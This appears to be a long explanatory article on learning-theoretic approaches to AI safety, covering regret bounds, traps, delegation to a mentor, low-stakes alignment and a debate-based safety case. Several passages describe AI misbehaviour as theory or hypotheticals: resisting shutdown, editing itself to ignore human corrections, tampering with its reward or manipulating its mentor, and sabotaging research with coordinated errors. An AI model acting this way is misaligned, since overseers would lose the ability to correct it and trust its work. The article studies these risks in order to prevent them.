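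Cohen and colleagues proved that every asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything, as long as the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose such an agent tries some sequence of actions only three times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring. A second environment could be identical until the fourth try and give maximal rewards forever afterwards. A program can simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But the two environments look the same to the agent until the fourth try, so it never makes that try in the second environment either. It therefore forgoes maximal rewards every time the situation recurs, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.

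Some actions the agent tries may destroy it. If a sequence of actions has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and the chance of surviving endless tries is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the end of these opportunities incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem applies to any event that the agent's history would reveal, so it also covers disasters that harm people and leave the agent intact.

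A stronger guarantee of optimality can therefore make an agent more dangerous. AIXI, which lacks the guarantee, can conclude that further exploration isn't worth the risk, although with a different prior it might walk into a trap. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore whatever the risk. Leike and Hutter make the same criticism of BayesExp, an agent that becomes optimal in a weaker, averaged sense, because it has to take exploratory actions it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. One of the 2020 theorem's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test this, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing out.

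Most theorists avoid the conflict by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. In Markov decision processes with this property, even a purely Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, whereas one designed for the wrong kind of random noise often does only slightly worse than expected. Their alternative is to have a mentor explore for the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also make the agent pessimistic about anything new.

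### A password

Learning can take impossibly long even without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal with a secret n-bit password, which the agent enters one bit at a time. If all n bits are right, the agent gets in and earns 1 per step for as long as it stays. Otherwise it earns nothing and starts again. An agent that knows the password can get in from any state in fewer than 2n steps, so the diameter is small. The environment is also simple, because the password and a short fixed program describe it completely.

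The agent can learn the password only by guessing. A 40-bit password has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 550 billion guesses on average, or 22 trillion steps. At a thousand steps per second, this takes about 700 years.

The password example rules out a regret bound that grows more slowly than T and only polynomially with the diameter and the length of the environment's description. If the password has n = 40 bits, then after 2⁴⁰ steps the agent has tested at most one in 40 of the possible passwords, so there is at least a 97.5 percent chance that it has earned nothing. Its expected regret is more than a trillion, but a bound of n²√T, for example, would allow only about 1.7 billion. The example does not rule out bounds that grow with the number of states, because the terminal has about 2ⁿ states, one for each string the agent can have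 entered so far. Kosoy attributes the difficulty to how theorists define such guarantees, not to the agent, since no agent could guess any faster.

### Is our world forgiving enough?

People learn by trial and error even though some mistakes are irreversible, and humanity has survived so far. In 2018, Kosoy suggested that this is because our environment is fairly favorable. It seems hard for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap, and many people rarely coordinate to try something unusual at the same time. History would then resemble episodic learning, with each human life as an episode. She considered this explanation speculative and noted that it isn't encouraging about our chances of surviving advanced AI.

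The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments. She argued that people avoid traps by thinking, and cited nuclear deterrence and the response to CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody could have discovered alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that people can build on what earlier generations learned, and that they acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent. Kosoy also asked why, if destruction was easy, evolution had never produced a gene that destroyed all life in billions of years. Taylor answered that most species have gone extinct, and that she wouldn't be satisfied with an outcome where 99 percent of people die, even if the rest could rebuild.

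Taylor also argued that fully exploring our current situation would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy countered that a learner needn't test what it already knows. One method, posterior sampling, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a period, and then picks again. An agent using this method would never start a nuclear war if it were certain that nuclear war is bad. But Taylor asked what would happen if the agent gave a 5 percent probability to nuclear war being good, for instance because it eliminates other destructive technologies. The agent would have a 5 percent chance of starting a war in each period. If its beliefs didn't change, war would be more likely than not within 14 periods.

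Kosoy thought the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy avoids war and would lose a lot of value if that hypothesis were true. She suggested a way to formalize this but had no theorem. Such a rule would prevent the war, but the agent would discard a hypothesis without evidence against it, and would have no guarantee of doing well if the hypothesis were true.

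When Kosoy used the two buttons to ask which environments a theory should exclude, Taylor said it should exclude neither. She preferred something closer to AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee for each environment. Kosoy objected, as she did again in 2023, that there is no obvious reason such an agent would do well in our world. Kosoy also defended some optimism, because early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and had few other ways to make progress. Taylor credited evolution with finding a prior that works, but agreed that we still need to explain why any simple prior works in our world.

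Taylor and Kosoy came closest to agreeing that our environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody pushes it too hard in an unusual direction. A very capable AI could break that condition. Taylor also predicted that no asymptotically optimal agent would be both useful and have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues supports her if the agent must cope with every computable environment. It doesn't refute Kosoy, who wanted to restrict the class to environments where an agent can learn about a danger before reaching it. The main open question is whether our world belongs to such a class.

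### The agent's own destruction

The formula for expected value treats the agent as separate from its environment. A real robot can break, and someone can hack its computer and change its software. Kosoy proposed treating any event that destroys or rewrites the agent as a move into a state it can't leave. The reward in that state should be the expected utility of the world continuing without the agent. If expected utility is 0.6 per step with the AI and 0.55 without it, switching the AI off lowers utility by 0.05 per step. If the designer enters a reward of 0 for this state, the apparent loss is 0.6 per step, and the AI has a much stronger reason to resist being switched off. An agent can't learn about such states by trial, because the first visit leaves it unable to use what it has learned.

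Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, object that regret guarantees assume a specified hypothesis class and a specified update rule, the procedure by which the agent learns from feedback. An agent that can edit its own code could change both. In their example, a learner at first responds to both task rewards and human corrections, then gradually reduces the weight of the corrections to almost zero. It still gets better at its task, so its performance may not reveal the change. They argue that an agent could have an incentive to do this whenever corrections reduce its expected reward. Their evidence includes a small synthetic study but no deployed systems.

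Kosoy's approach would count a harmful edit as a trap, so the loss would appear in the agent's regret. But the two-button argument would then apply to edits too. If the agent can't tell in advance which edits are harmful, no regret bound can hold without a further assumption. And an edit that increases the stated reward while making the agent ignore human corrections adds no regret.

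## Delegative learning: handing control to a mentor

A regret bound is possible in a world with traps if the agent can ask for help from someone who already knows where the traps are. Kosoy studied this arrangement from 2017 to 2019 and called it delegative learning. She calls the helper an advisor, while other researchers say mentor. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates the choice of action to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees what the mentor chooses and what happens next. Kosoy had in mind tasks such as surgery, rescue work or controlling a spaceship, where one mistake can be fatal and a simulation may leave out too much to be useful for training.

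### A reward that only the mentor knows

In the earliest version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and never receives a reward signal. The mentor knows both, and the agent must infer what is valuable from the mentor's choices. The bound therefore limits regret under a reward function the agent was never given, as Kosoy's 2018 argument for alignment proofs requires.

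The mentor may make mistakes, but costly ones must be rare. Let V be the best expected value still achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q(a) the best value achievable after action a. The mentor's probability of choosing a must be at most

exp(−β(V − Q(a)))

times the probability of the mentor's most likely action. The number β measures how rational the mentor is. One consequence of the formula is that the most likely action is always optimal.

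Let t be the agent's horizon, roughly the number of rounds it cares about. Kosoy proved that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), a Bayesian agent can bring its regret, as a share of the total, to zero as t grows. The agent gives nonzero prior probability to every hypothesis on a finite or countable list, where each hypothesis specifies an environment, a reward function and a mentor. The result holds whichever hypothesis on the list is true.

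Kosoy gives an example with three actions. One leads to a trap with no further reward, one gives no reward but does no harm, and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and β is 100,000. Entering the trap loses the entire value, so the mentor's chance of doing it is at most about e^(−100,000), which is effectively zero. Taking the harmless action once loses only a millionth of the value, so the mentor may take it up to e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times as often as the best action. At worst, the mentor wastes 47.5 percent of rounds this way.

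An agent that always delegated could then lose 475,000. If it instead delegates for 10,000 rounds and then repeats the mentor's most frequent action, it loses about 4,750 in those rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it settles on the wrong action is less than four in a million, so its regret is under half a percent of the total.

The number 10,000 is a million to the power of 2/3, the same exponent that appears in the theorem. The agent in Kosoy's proof delegates whenever every available action has an expected loss above some threshold. A commenter explained how to choose the threshold. If it is 1/(β·t^(1/x)), the agent loses up to about t^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone for t rounds. It delegates in at most about t^(2/x) rounds, losing about 1/β in each. A lower threshold reduces the loss from acting alone but leads to more delegation. The two losses grow at the same rate when 1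 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3 and the combined loss is about t^(2/3)/β. This share of the total goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

The theorem assumes that the mentor in effect knows the true environment. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic but sees no way to drop it entirely, for the reason illustrated by the two-button example.

She also proved a version for a mentor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent treats those beliefs as well calibrated, it eventually does as well as any agent could, judged by the mentor's beliefs. Suppose a mentor is 80 percent sure that button A leads to heaven. The agent learns to press A, which the mentor expects to achieve 80 percent of the maximum, and the mentor expects no other policy to do better. If the mentor is wrong, the agent goes to hell and has the maximum possible regret.

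### A mentor who avoids traps

Later that year, Kosoy (2017) assumed much less about the mentor in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a nearly optimal action with some minimum probability ε in every situation. However, the agent must see the reward itself, and the environment must have finitely many states. Total regret over n rounds grows as n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for the earlier theorem. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is about 32,000 instead of 10,000.

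Such a mentor can be very bad at the task. In a bandit problem, where no action does lasting harm, even a mentor who chooses at random qualifies. The agent can therefore become far better than its mentor. If a task takes 20 steps and the mentor gets each one right 10 percent of the time, the mentor will complete the task about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but an agent that has learned which steps are right can complete it every time.

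The theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy, but it assumes that every move in that policy is one the mentor sometimes makes. It therefore doesn't cover an AI that needs to find a move no person would try. It also lacks the main attraction of the earlier version, because the agent now relies on a reward signal that somebody has to get right.

### When the agent asks

Kosoy's 2019 paper spells out the algorithm. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the mentor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

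1. Every T rounds, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it finds the action that is best in the long run under that hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still in play. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take the action, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
4. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
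5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check until it next picks a hypothesis. If no action passes, it delegates.

The check works because a mentor who never enters traps reveals which actions are safe. The agent can take an action it has never seen the mentor take, as long as the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Suppose the agent facing the two buttons picks the hypothesis that A leads to heaven. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never press A, so the agent delegates. The mentor presses A, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent reaches heaven with no regret.

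Apart from the check and the cutoff, this is posterior sampling. The check would prevent the nuclear war that Taylor worried about, because the remaining hypotheses imply that the mentor would never start one.

The agent needs the cutoff so that it can take small risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the agent delegate indefinitely. The cutoff may also make the agent drop the true hypothesis, but the probability of this is at most η(N − 1).

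### The size of the bound

Kosoy bounds the average regret across the N hypotheses, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a constant C times the sum of four terms:

| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| ηN | Dropping the true hypothesis |
| τ/T | Ending an interval in a worse state than necessary |
| √((1 − γ)·T·ln N/η) | Following a wrong hypothesis |
| (1 − γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η² | Delegating |

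Here γ is the discount factor, so the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and A is the number of actions. τ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do, and it tends to be larger in environments that take longer to settle down.

A lower cutoff makes the agent less likely to drop the truth but increases the last two terms. Longer intervals reduce the second term and also increase the last two. All four terms shrink at the same rate if η falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ close enough to 1, the regret under each hypothesis is then at most

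C·[N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(τ + 1)·(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it depends heavily on the number of hypotheses. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and C assumed to be 1, since the paper doesn't give its value, the bound falls below 1, the most an agent can lose, only for horizons longer than about 320 million rounds. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percent takes about 3.2 trillion rounds, or 100,000 years at one round per second. With 20 hypotheses, this takes about 83 times as long. The algorithm may do much better in practice, and Kosoy expects other kinds of bound to be possible. As it stands, the theorem shows that learning with traps is possible in principle, but it couldn't be used to certify a real system.

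The agent rarely needs help. In the example with 3.2 trillion rounds, it has at least an 80 percent chance of delegating no more than 5.7 million times, which is fewer than two in every million rounds. The proof tracks the agent's uncertainty, which starts at ln N if it has N equally likely hypotheses. The agent delegates only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η conflict with its planned action, so watching the mentor reduces its uncertainty by at least about ηε on average. Since uncertainty can't fall below zero, the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε).

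### A different policy for each horizon

A reader of the first theorem objected, asking how regret could be sublinear when the mentor has some chance, however small, of entering a trap, and so does an agent that relies on the mentor. If that chance is p, the expected loss over t rounds is about pt or more, which is at least linear in t.

Kosoy answered that the theorem describes a family of policies, one for each horizon. Both the agent and the mentor become more careful as the horizon grows, so p gets smaller. With two hypotheses, for example, the agent in her proof drops the true one with a probability of at most t^(−1/3), which is 10 percent for a horizon of 1,000 rounds and 1 percent for a million. Even if the agent then loses everything, the expected loss from this error is at most 100 over 1,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, so it grows no faster than t^(2/3).

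Choosing a separate policy for each horizon can help even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose the agent gets no reward until it presses a button, and pressing it in round n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n in every later round. An agent that presses in round 100 loses 1 percent of the possible reward in every later round, and one that never presses gets nothing, so no single policy has sublinear regret. But an agent that knows it has t rounds can press in round √t and lose only about 2√t in total.

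The designer of a real system has to choose one horizon and one policy, and that policy's chance of entering a trap doesn't shrink as the system runs. In the 2019 version, the mentor never enters a trap, but the agent may if it drops the true hypothesis, so the theorem allows the agent to be more dangerous than its mentor. A designer could reduce this risk by choosing a lower cutoff than the one that gives the best regret bound. With 10 hypotheses, a cutoff of one in ten million keeps the chance of dropping the true one below one in a million. But if ε is 0.1, the limit on the expected number of delegations then rises to roughly 230 million, ignoring constants.

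### Tampering as a trap

An agent might sabotage its reward signal, manipulate the mentor or replace the mentor with someone else. Kosoy calls the resulting situations corrupt and, in the theorem that assumes only that the mentor is sane, treats them as traps.

The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. An agent that hacks its reward signal to show 1 forever gets 0 in this simplified environment. Kosoy assumes the mentor never causes corruption and that some nearly optimal policy avoids it. The best achievable value is then almost the same in the simplified environment as in the real one. The agent also gets at least as much in the real environment as in the simplified one, because corrupt states there are worth at least 0. Low regret in the simplified environment therefore means low regret in the real one.

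This requires any two hypotheses to agree about the reward in situations that both consider uncorrupt. The agent can be unsure whether somebody has tampered with the signal, but not about what people want when the signal is intact. The earlier theorem, where the agent has to learn the reward, puts a harsher condition on the mentor, who must act as if corruption would cause the agent to do as much damage as possible from then on. Kosoy thought this was much too strong, since by the time corruption occurred the agent might have learned enough to notice it and carry on without the mentor.

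The theorem covers environments with traps, which are states the agent can't return from. Michael Cohen questioned this in a comment, where he suspected that the theorem applies only if an agent can always get back to where it was. He pointed to a step in the proof that discards every state the agent can't reach from its starting point, but that step keeps any trap the agent can reach.

Kosoy herself made a more serious criticism, that real people don't meet the condition on the mentor. She wrote that the condition also makes the theorem unsuitable for the purpose she cared about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes. A mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need such an AI. But the mentor may be unable to prevent some catastrophes alone, such as one caused by another group's uncontrolled AI. In a follow-up the next month, she allowed the mentor a small probability of losing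 long-term value or causing corruption.

### A falling brick

Another commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* imagined an agent that gets hit by a brick in round 2, whatever its horizon, even though it could have dodged. If the blow has no lasting effect, the agent can still count as having learned its environment, because its value approaches the best possible value as the horizon grows.

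The commenter used the example to argue that Kosoy's definition of an avoidable event is almost empty for brief harms. That argument assumes one safe round is enough, but the definition requires that some good policy can avoid the event for longer than the horizon. The commenter is still right about the theorem, because it limits only lost value. With a horizon of a million rounds, one round without reward reduces the total reward by a millionth, and the bound in the worked example above allows a far larger loss.

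The same applies if the brick hits a bystander and the reward function counts the injury as one bad round. To have the guarantee cover such an injury, a designer could make the reward function count it as a permanent loss, which would make the injury a trap. The mentor would then have to be someone who never risks causing such an injury.

### A mentor in the middle of someone else's plan

Taylor questioned whether a suitable mentor would exist once the AI was at work. Someone who acts sensibly when left alone may not do so after taking over halfway through a plan they don't understand. In her example, the AI is building a nuclear reactor and hands control to a mentor who doesn't know how reactors work. To judge which actions are catastrophic, the mentor would need to understand much of what the AI knows.

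Kosoy traced the problem to the mentor's unrecorded thoughts. A person's next action depends on what they have been thinking as well as on what has happened so far. If an AI acts exactly as the mentor would have, the mentor has a record of the actions but not of the reasoning behind them, and so can't pick up where the AI left off. In principle the mentor could reconstruct the reasoning from the actions, but this would take an impossible amount of computation.

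Her remedy was for the mentor to keep as full a diary of their reasoning as possible. The AI would learn to keep the diary too, since that is part of how the mentor behaves. A mentor wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of how it works, so the AI wouldn't either.

Taylor replied that this is essentially the same as making the AI transparent. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in not needing a separate technique for transparency, since it would follow from delegation and the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world.

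Kosoy hoped for a formal analysis of the idea but didn't have one. The assumption about side effects is also awkward, since the diary is useful only if it influences what the mentor does. A convincing but wrong explanation of the reactor could lead the mentor to take a dangerous step. The mentor would then no longer meet the theorem's condition, even though both the mentor and the AI had kept the diary honestly.

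### Paying for every question

In these theorems, the agent's only loss from delegating is the difference between the mentor's choice and the best one. Kosoy notes that the first theorem would still hold if each delegation carried a fixed penalty. The agent delegates about t^(2/3) times, so the total penalty becomes negligible compared with t. Whether a learner can keep the total this low depends on how it decides when to delegate.

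Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study this in what they call a bandit alignment problem. An agent chooses among several levers, and each pull produces an outcome of 1 or 0. If a lever gives 1 with probability φ, and θ measures how much a person prefers 1 to 0 from that lever, the expected reward is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

A lever with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.82 to someone with θ = 0.9, but 0.18 to someone with θ = 0.1. The agent sees outcomes but never rewards. It can ask the person about a lever, and the person says yes with probability θ, but each question carries a penalty of 1. Unlike Kosoy's mentor, this person doesn't have to know anything about the environment. There are also no traps.

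An agent that never asks can't do better than chance. At the start, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its average is 0.5, and the expected reward of every lever is 0.5φ + 0.5(1 − φ) = 0.5. The agent may learn exactly how each lever behaves and still have no reason to prefer one. Posterior sampling makes this mistake. It takes only actions that would be best under some hypothesis, and a question that costs 1 never is. (Kosoy's algorithm avoids the problem because its safety check triggers the delegation.)

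Asking on a regular schedule also fails. An agent that asks at least once every 1,000 rounds has a regret of at least T/1,000 after T rounds, which is linear. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret is also linear for an agent that explores for a fixed period and then only exploits what it has learned. However long it explores, there is some chance that it settles on the wrong lever, and it never corrects the mistake. They see this pattern in how companies align language models, by collecting human feedback and then deploying the model.

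That result applies when the exploration period stays the same as the run gets longer. It doesn't apply to the headline site's explore-first method, which explores longer when it expects more visitors and so is also a family of policies. A single policy with sublinear regret has to keep asking forever, but less and less often.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling achieves sublinear regret in their problem. An agent using this method weighs the expected loss from each action against how much it would learn, so it asks a question when the information justifies the loss. Their lower bounds on regret apply only to particular strategies, so they do not establish how much regret even the best strategy must incur to learn what a person wants.

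## Small total loss and single disasters

In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, pulling the wrong lever loses at most one unit of reward, so a designer may need only a limit on total loss. Such a limit also gives some protection in surgery and rescue work, Kosoy's examples of tasks where one mistake can be fatal. If good rounds can't cancel out bad ones, each disaster adds D to regret, and expected regret is at most R, then the expected number of disasters is at most R/D. With R = 100 and D = 10,000, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 percent.

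This protection is weaker than it looks, because R usually grows with the length of the run. Most regret bounds are also proportional to the largest loss possible in one round. If a designer makes the penalty for a disaster ten times as large in the reward function, the bound therefore also becomes ten times as large, and R/D stays the same.

### When no single decision matters much

Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, avoids the problem by assuming that the situation is low-stakes. This means that people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out situations where an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. Under this assumption, if an AI tried to do either, retraining would change its behavior before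 anything irreversible happened.

Let U(y) be the expected utility if the AI gives the output y now and an aligned AI makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that the choice of a single output can change U, and let k be the number of steps before the AI can learn from a decision. The goal is for the AI's total utility after T steps to fall short of an aligned AI's by at most the order of ρk√T.

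Under this definition, the loss from each decision includes all its later consequences. Suppose an aligned AI would achieve a utility of 100 over three decisions. The actual AI's first decision reduces what an aligned successor could achieve to 98, its second changes nothing, and its third reduces the total to 95. The losses of 2, 0 and 3 add up to the regret of 5. Unlike the episode-by-episode accounting that Kosoy criticized, this definition attributes the whole loss from wrecking the AI's surroundings to the decision that caused it, so a trap produces a large ρ.

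For example, an AI might make 10,000 decisions with a total value of 10,000, with k equal to 10. Ignoring constants, if no decision can lose more than 1, the bound ρk√T is 1,000, or a tenth of the total. If one decision can lose 100, the bound is 100,000, which is useless because it is ten times the total. Both bounds allow 1,000 mistakes of the largest possible size. The low-stakes condition makes the bound useful by limiting how much each mistake can lose.

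Christiano argues that a sound objective is then enough. When the AI faces new kinds of decisions, it may do badly for a while, but continued training on those decisions will correct it. Because each decision matters little, the losses while it adapts are small. Designers still need a reward that scores decisions correctly, but they don't have to anticipate every tricky decision.

The mathematical support for this is incomplete. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano still expects a similar result if the benchmark is the best aligned model that training can find, but his argument is heuristic. It is also impossible to calculate U exactly, because the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

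Low stakes also don't make an AI harmless. Christiano imagines a world where any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin that world if people couldn't understand the steps, and retraining wouldn't help if each step earned a high reward.

### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) build the low-stakes condition into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine a company that uses an AI agent for AI research and wants to show that the agent won't sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, on tasks that would take a person one to two weeks. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data center.

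People may not be able to judge such work directly, so the training has two AI systems debate. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges helps decide the result of the debate, which determines the rewards. If honesty is the best strategy for both sides, good debaters should rarely give wrong answers.

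After deployment, the debates continue over whether each action is the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the agent with the same reward as before. The finished paper must also pass several debates. Buhl and colleagues expect the original training to provide a limit on the agent's error rate, which researchers could use to prove a regret bound for the continued training.

The company would still have to show that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error does as much damage as a highly skilled adversary could manage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and makes errors in 0.1 percent of them on average, or 10 per run. If 20 well-chosen bad actions are enough to sabotage the research, the agent could do so in half of its runs, make no errors in the other half, and still average 10 errors per run. Resetting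 the data center limits how many bad actions the agent can coordinate.

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which still lack strong support:

| Assumption | Support in the 2025 sketch |
|---|---|
| Training finds nearly optimal strategies, and the models don't hold back from trying strategies that would earn high rewards | Early ideas; a major gap |
| A debater can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find | A new debate method designed to prevent this |
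| Small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer | None yet, but the method gives no answer when this fails |
| A debate that covered every argument and counterargument would usually reach the truth | Theoretical arguments, with possible exceptions |
| The human judges and the model that imitates them make no large systematic errors | Proposed tests, such as trial debates |
| Retraining is frequent enough to stop the error rate from rising | Checks that the company would have to make |
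| The data center is secure, and the agent is not extremely superhuman | Part of the imagined setting |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* adds that continued training bounds regret only on average, so single errors could still occur. It asks whether developers could apply something like continued training to candidate actions before the agent carries them out. This would matter most where one error could do large-scale harm.

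*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for focusing on systems that companies have already built. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it begins with the choice of a restricted setting and a training method.

### Low regret with no limit on the worst state

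Without the low-stakes condition, a good regret bound can coexist with unlimited damage. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, proves this for a simple problem in adaptive control, the study of how to steer a machine while learning how it behaves. The machine's state x should stay close to 0, where it starts. At each step, the state changes according to

x_new = a·x + u + w,

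where u is the controller's push and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1, which an adversary may choose. The number a is fixed, but the controller knows only that it lies within some range. Let this range be −5 to 5. If a is 5, any deviation from 0 becomes five times as large at each step unless the controller pushes back.

If a were known, a controller could push by −a·x and keep the state within 1 of zero. Ho proves that when a is unknown, the best limit any controller can guarantee is 6. The controller that achieves it tracks which values of a fit its observations and pushes as if a were the midpoint of that range. In the worst case, a disturbance first moves the state to 1. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller doesn't push. If a is 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 6. No smaller a could have produced a 6, so this observation determines a exactly, and the controller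 can keep the state within 1 from then on.

This controller's regret can grow linearly when the loss at each step is the state's distance from 0. Suppose a is 1, the first disturbance is 1/6, and there are no others. The controller guesses that a is 0 and doesn't push, so the state stays at 1/6. It learns nothing about a, because any a from −5 to 5 could have kept the state there with a suitable disturbance. A controller that knew a would have returned the state to 0 in one step. After 2,000 steps, the regret is 1,999/6, or about 333, even though the state has never been more than 1/6 from its target.

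Ho's second controller behaves in the same way but occasionally adds a deliberate push, and these pushes become larger and rarer. Each step has a cost of 1 if the state is more than, say, 1.5 from zero, and 0 otherwise. A large push lets the controller estimate a so precisely that it soon recovers, with at most three steps with a cost of 1 per push after an initial learning period. Suppose it adds pushes of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 at steps 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After a million steps, its regret is at most about 12 plus a constant, but the state has been about 100,000 from zero. Spacing the pushes further apart can make regret grow arbitrarily slowly, but the state's distance from zero still has no upper limit.

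This cost function treats a state of 2 the same as a state of 100,000, but the problem remains if the cost is instead the distance from 0. Ho shows that a controller can double the time between pushes, make each push proportional to the square root of the time so far, and have regret of order √T. In simulations with pushes of 10√t at step t, regret stayed below about 34√T, or roughly 34,000 after a million steps. The cautious controller can lose about 167,000 in that time by staying at 1/6, so it can have higher regret than the controller that has pushed the state past 7,000.

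The result concerns one very simple machine, but it proves that neither guarantee implies the other. Christiano's condition excludes the second controller, because no fixed ρ can cover pushes of unlimited size.

### Harm as part of the objective

A designer who cares about a particular harm can include it in the objective. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) does this for decisions such as medical treatment. A treatment harms a patient if the outcome is worse than that patient would have had with a reference treatment. In the paper's example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery at both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is the worse option in half the cases. Using surgery only the first time reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

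Their algorithm learns from past records and tries to maximize

outcome − β × harm rate,

where β is the weight on harm. Their first theorem bounds regret by this combined score. But a bound on the combined score doesn't necessarily limit harm, because a better outcome can make up for it. For example, with β = 10:

| | Outcome | Harm rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 5 | 0.1 | 4 |
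| Treatment B | 8.99 | 0.5 | 3.99 |

An algorithm that always chooses B has a regret of only 0.01 per patient, but it harms an extra 40 percent of patients. If the scores were closer, the regret would be smaller, but the extra harm would be almost the same.

Li and colleagues therefore assume a margin condition, meaning that such near-ties are rare. The gap in a situation is the difference between the long-run scores of the best and second-best actions. For any t above 0, the probability of a gap between 0 and t must be at most C·t^α, where C and α are positive constants. A larger α means fewer near-ties.

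The proof divides wrong choices into two groups. Those with gaps below t are rare because of the margin condition. The others each lose at least t, so if the average regret per choice is r, they make up at most a share r/t of all choices. The total share of wrong choices is therefore at most

C·t^α + r/t.

With C = 1, α = 1 and r = 0.0001, choosing t = 0.01 limits wrong choices to 2 percent. Raising α to 3 and t to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.2 percent. If each choice affects only the current outcome, the harm rate can exceed the best policy's by no more than the share of wrong choices.

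If choices have lasting effects, the bound has to be larger. A wrong choice at the start of 100 steps is only 1 percent of all choices, but it could cause harm in the other 99 steps as well. The published proof leaves out a factor for this, so its bound on extra harm can be much too small. The proof also doesn't account for exact ties. If treatment B had an outcome of 9, both treatments would score 4, and an algorithm could choose B every time with no regret. The margin condition doesn't exclude this because it restricts only gaps above 0.

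Even a corrected theorem would limit only harm beyond what the best policy causes, and the best policy still causes harm whenever the benefits outweigh the penalty. Li and colleagues tested their method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy chosen without regard to harm had an estimated harm rate of 26.8 percent. With β = 7, the rate fell to between 6.5 and 7.7 percent, while the average outcome fell from about 6.1 to about 5. The rate is a range because it depends on how closely the outcomes of different treatments are related, which the researchers had to assume because no patient receives two treatments at once.

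### Suboptimal or catastrophic

An agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still do a lot of good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference values. One is the baseline value, V₀, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. It resembles the benchmark in Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, which is how well the user would do without the agent's help.

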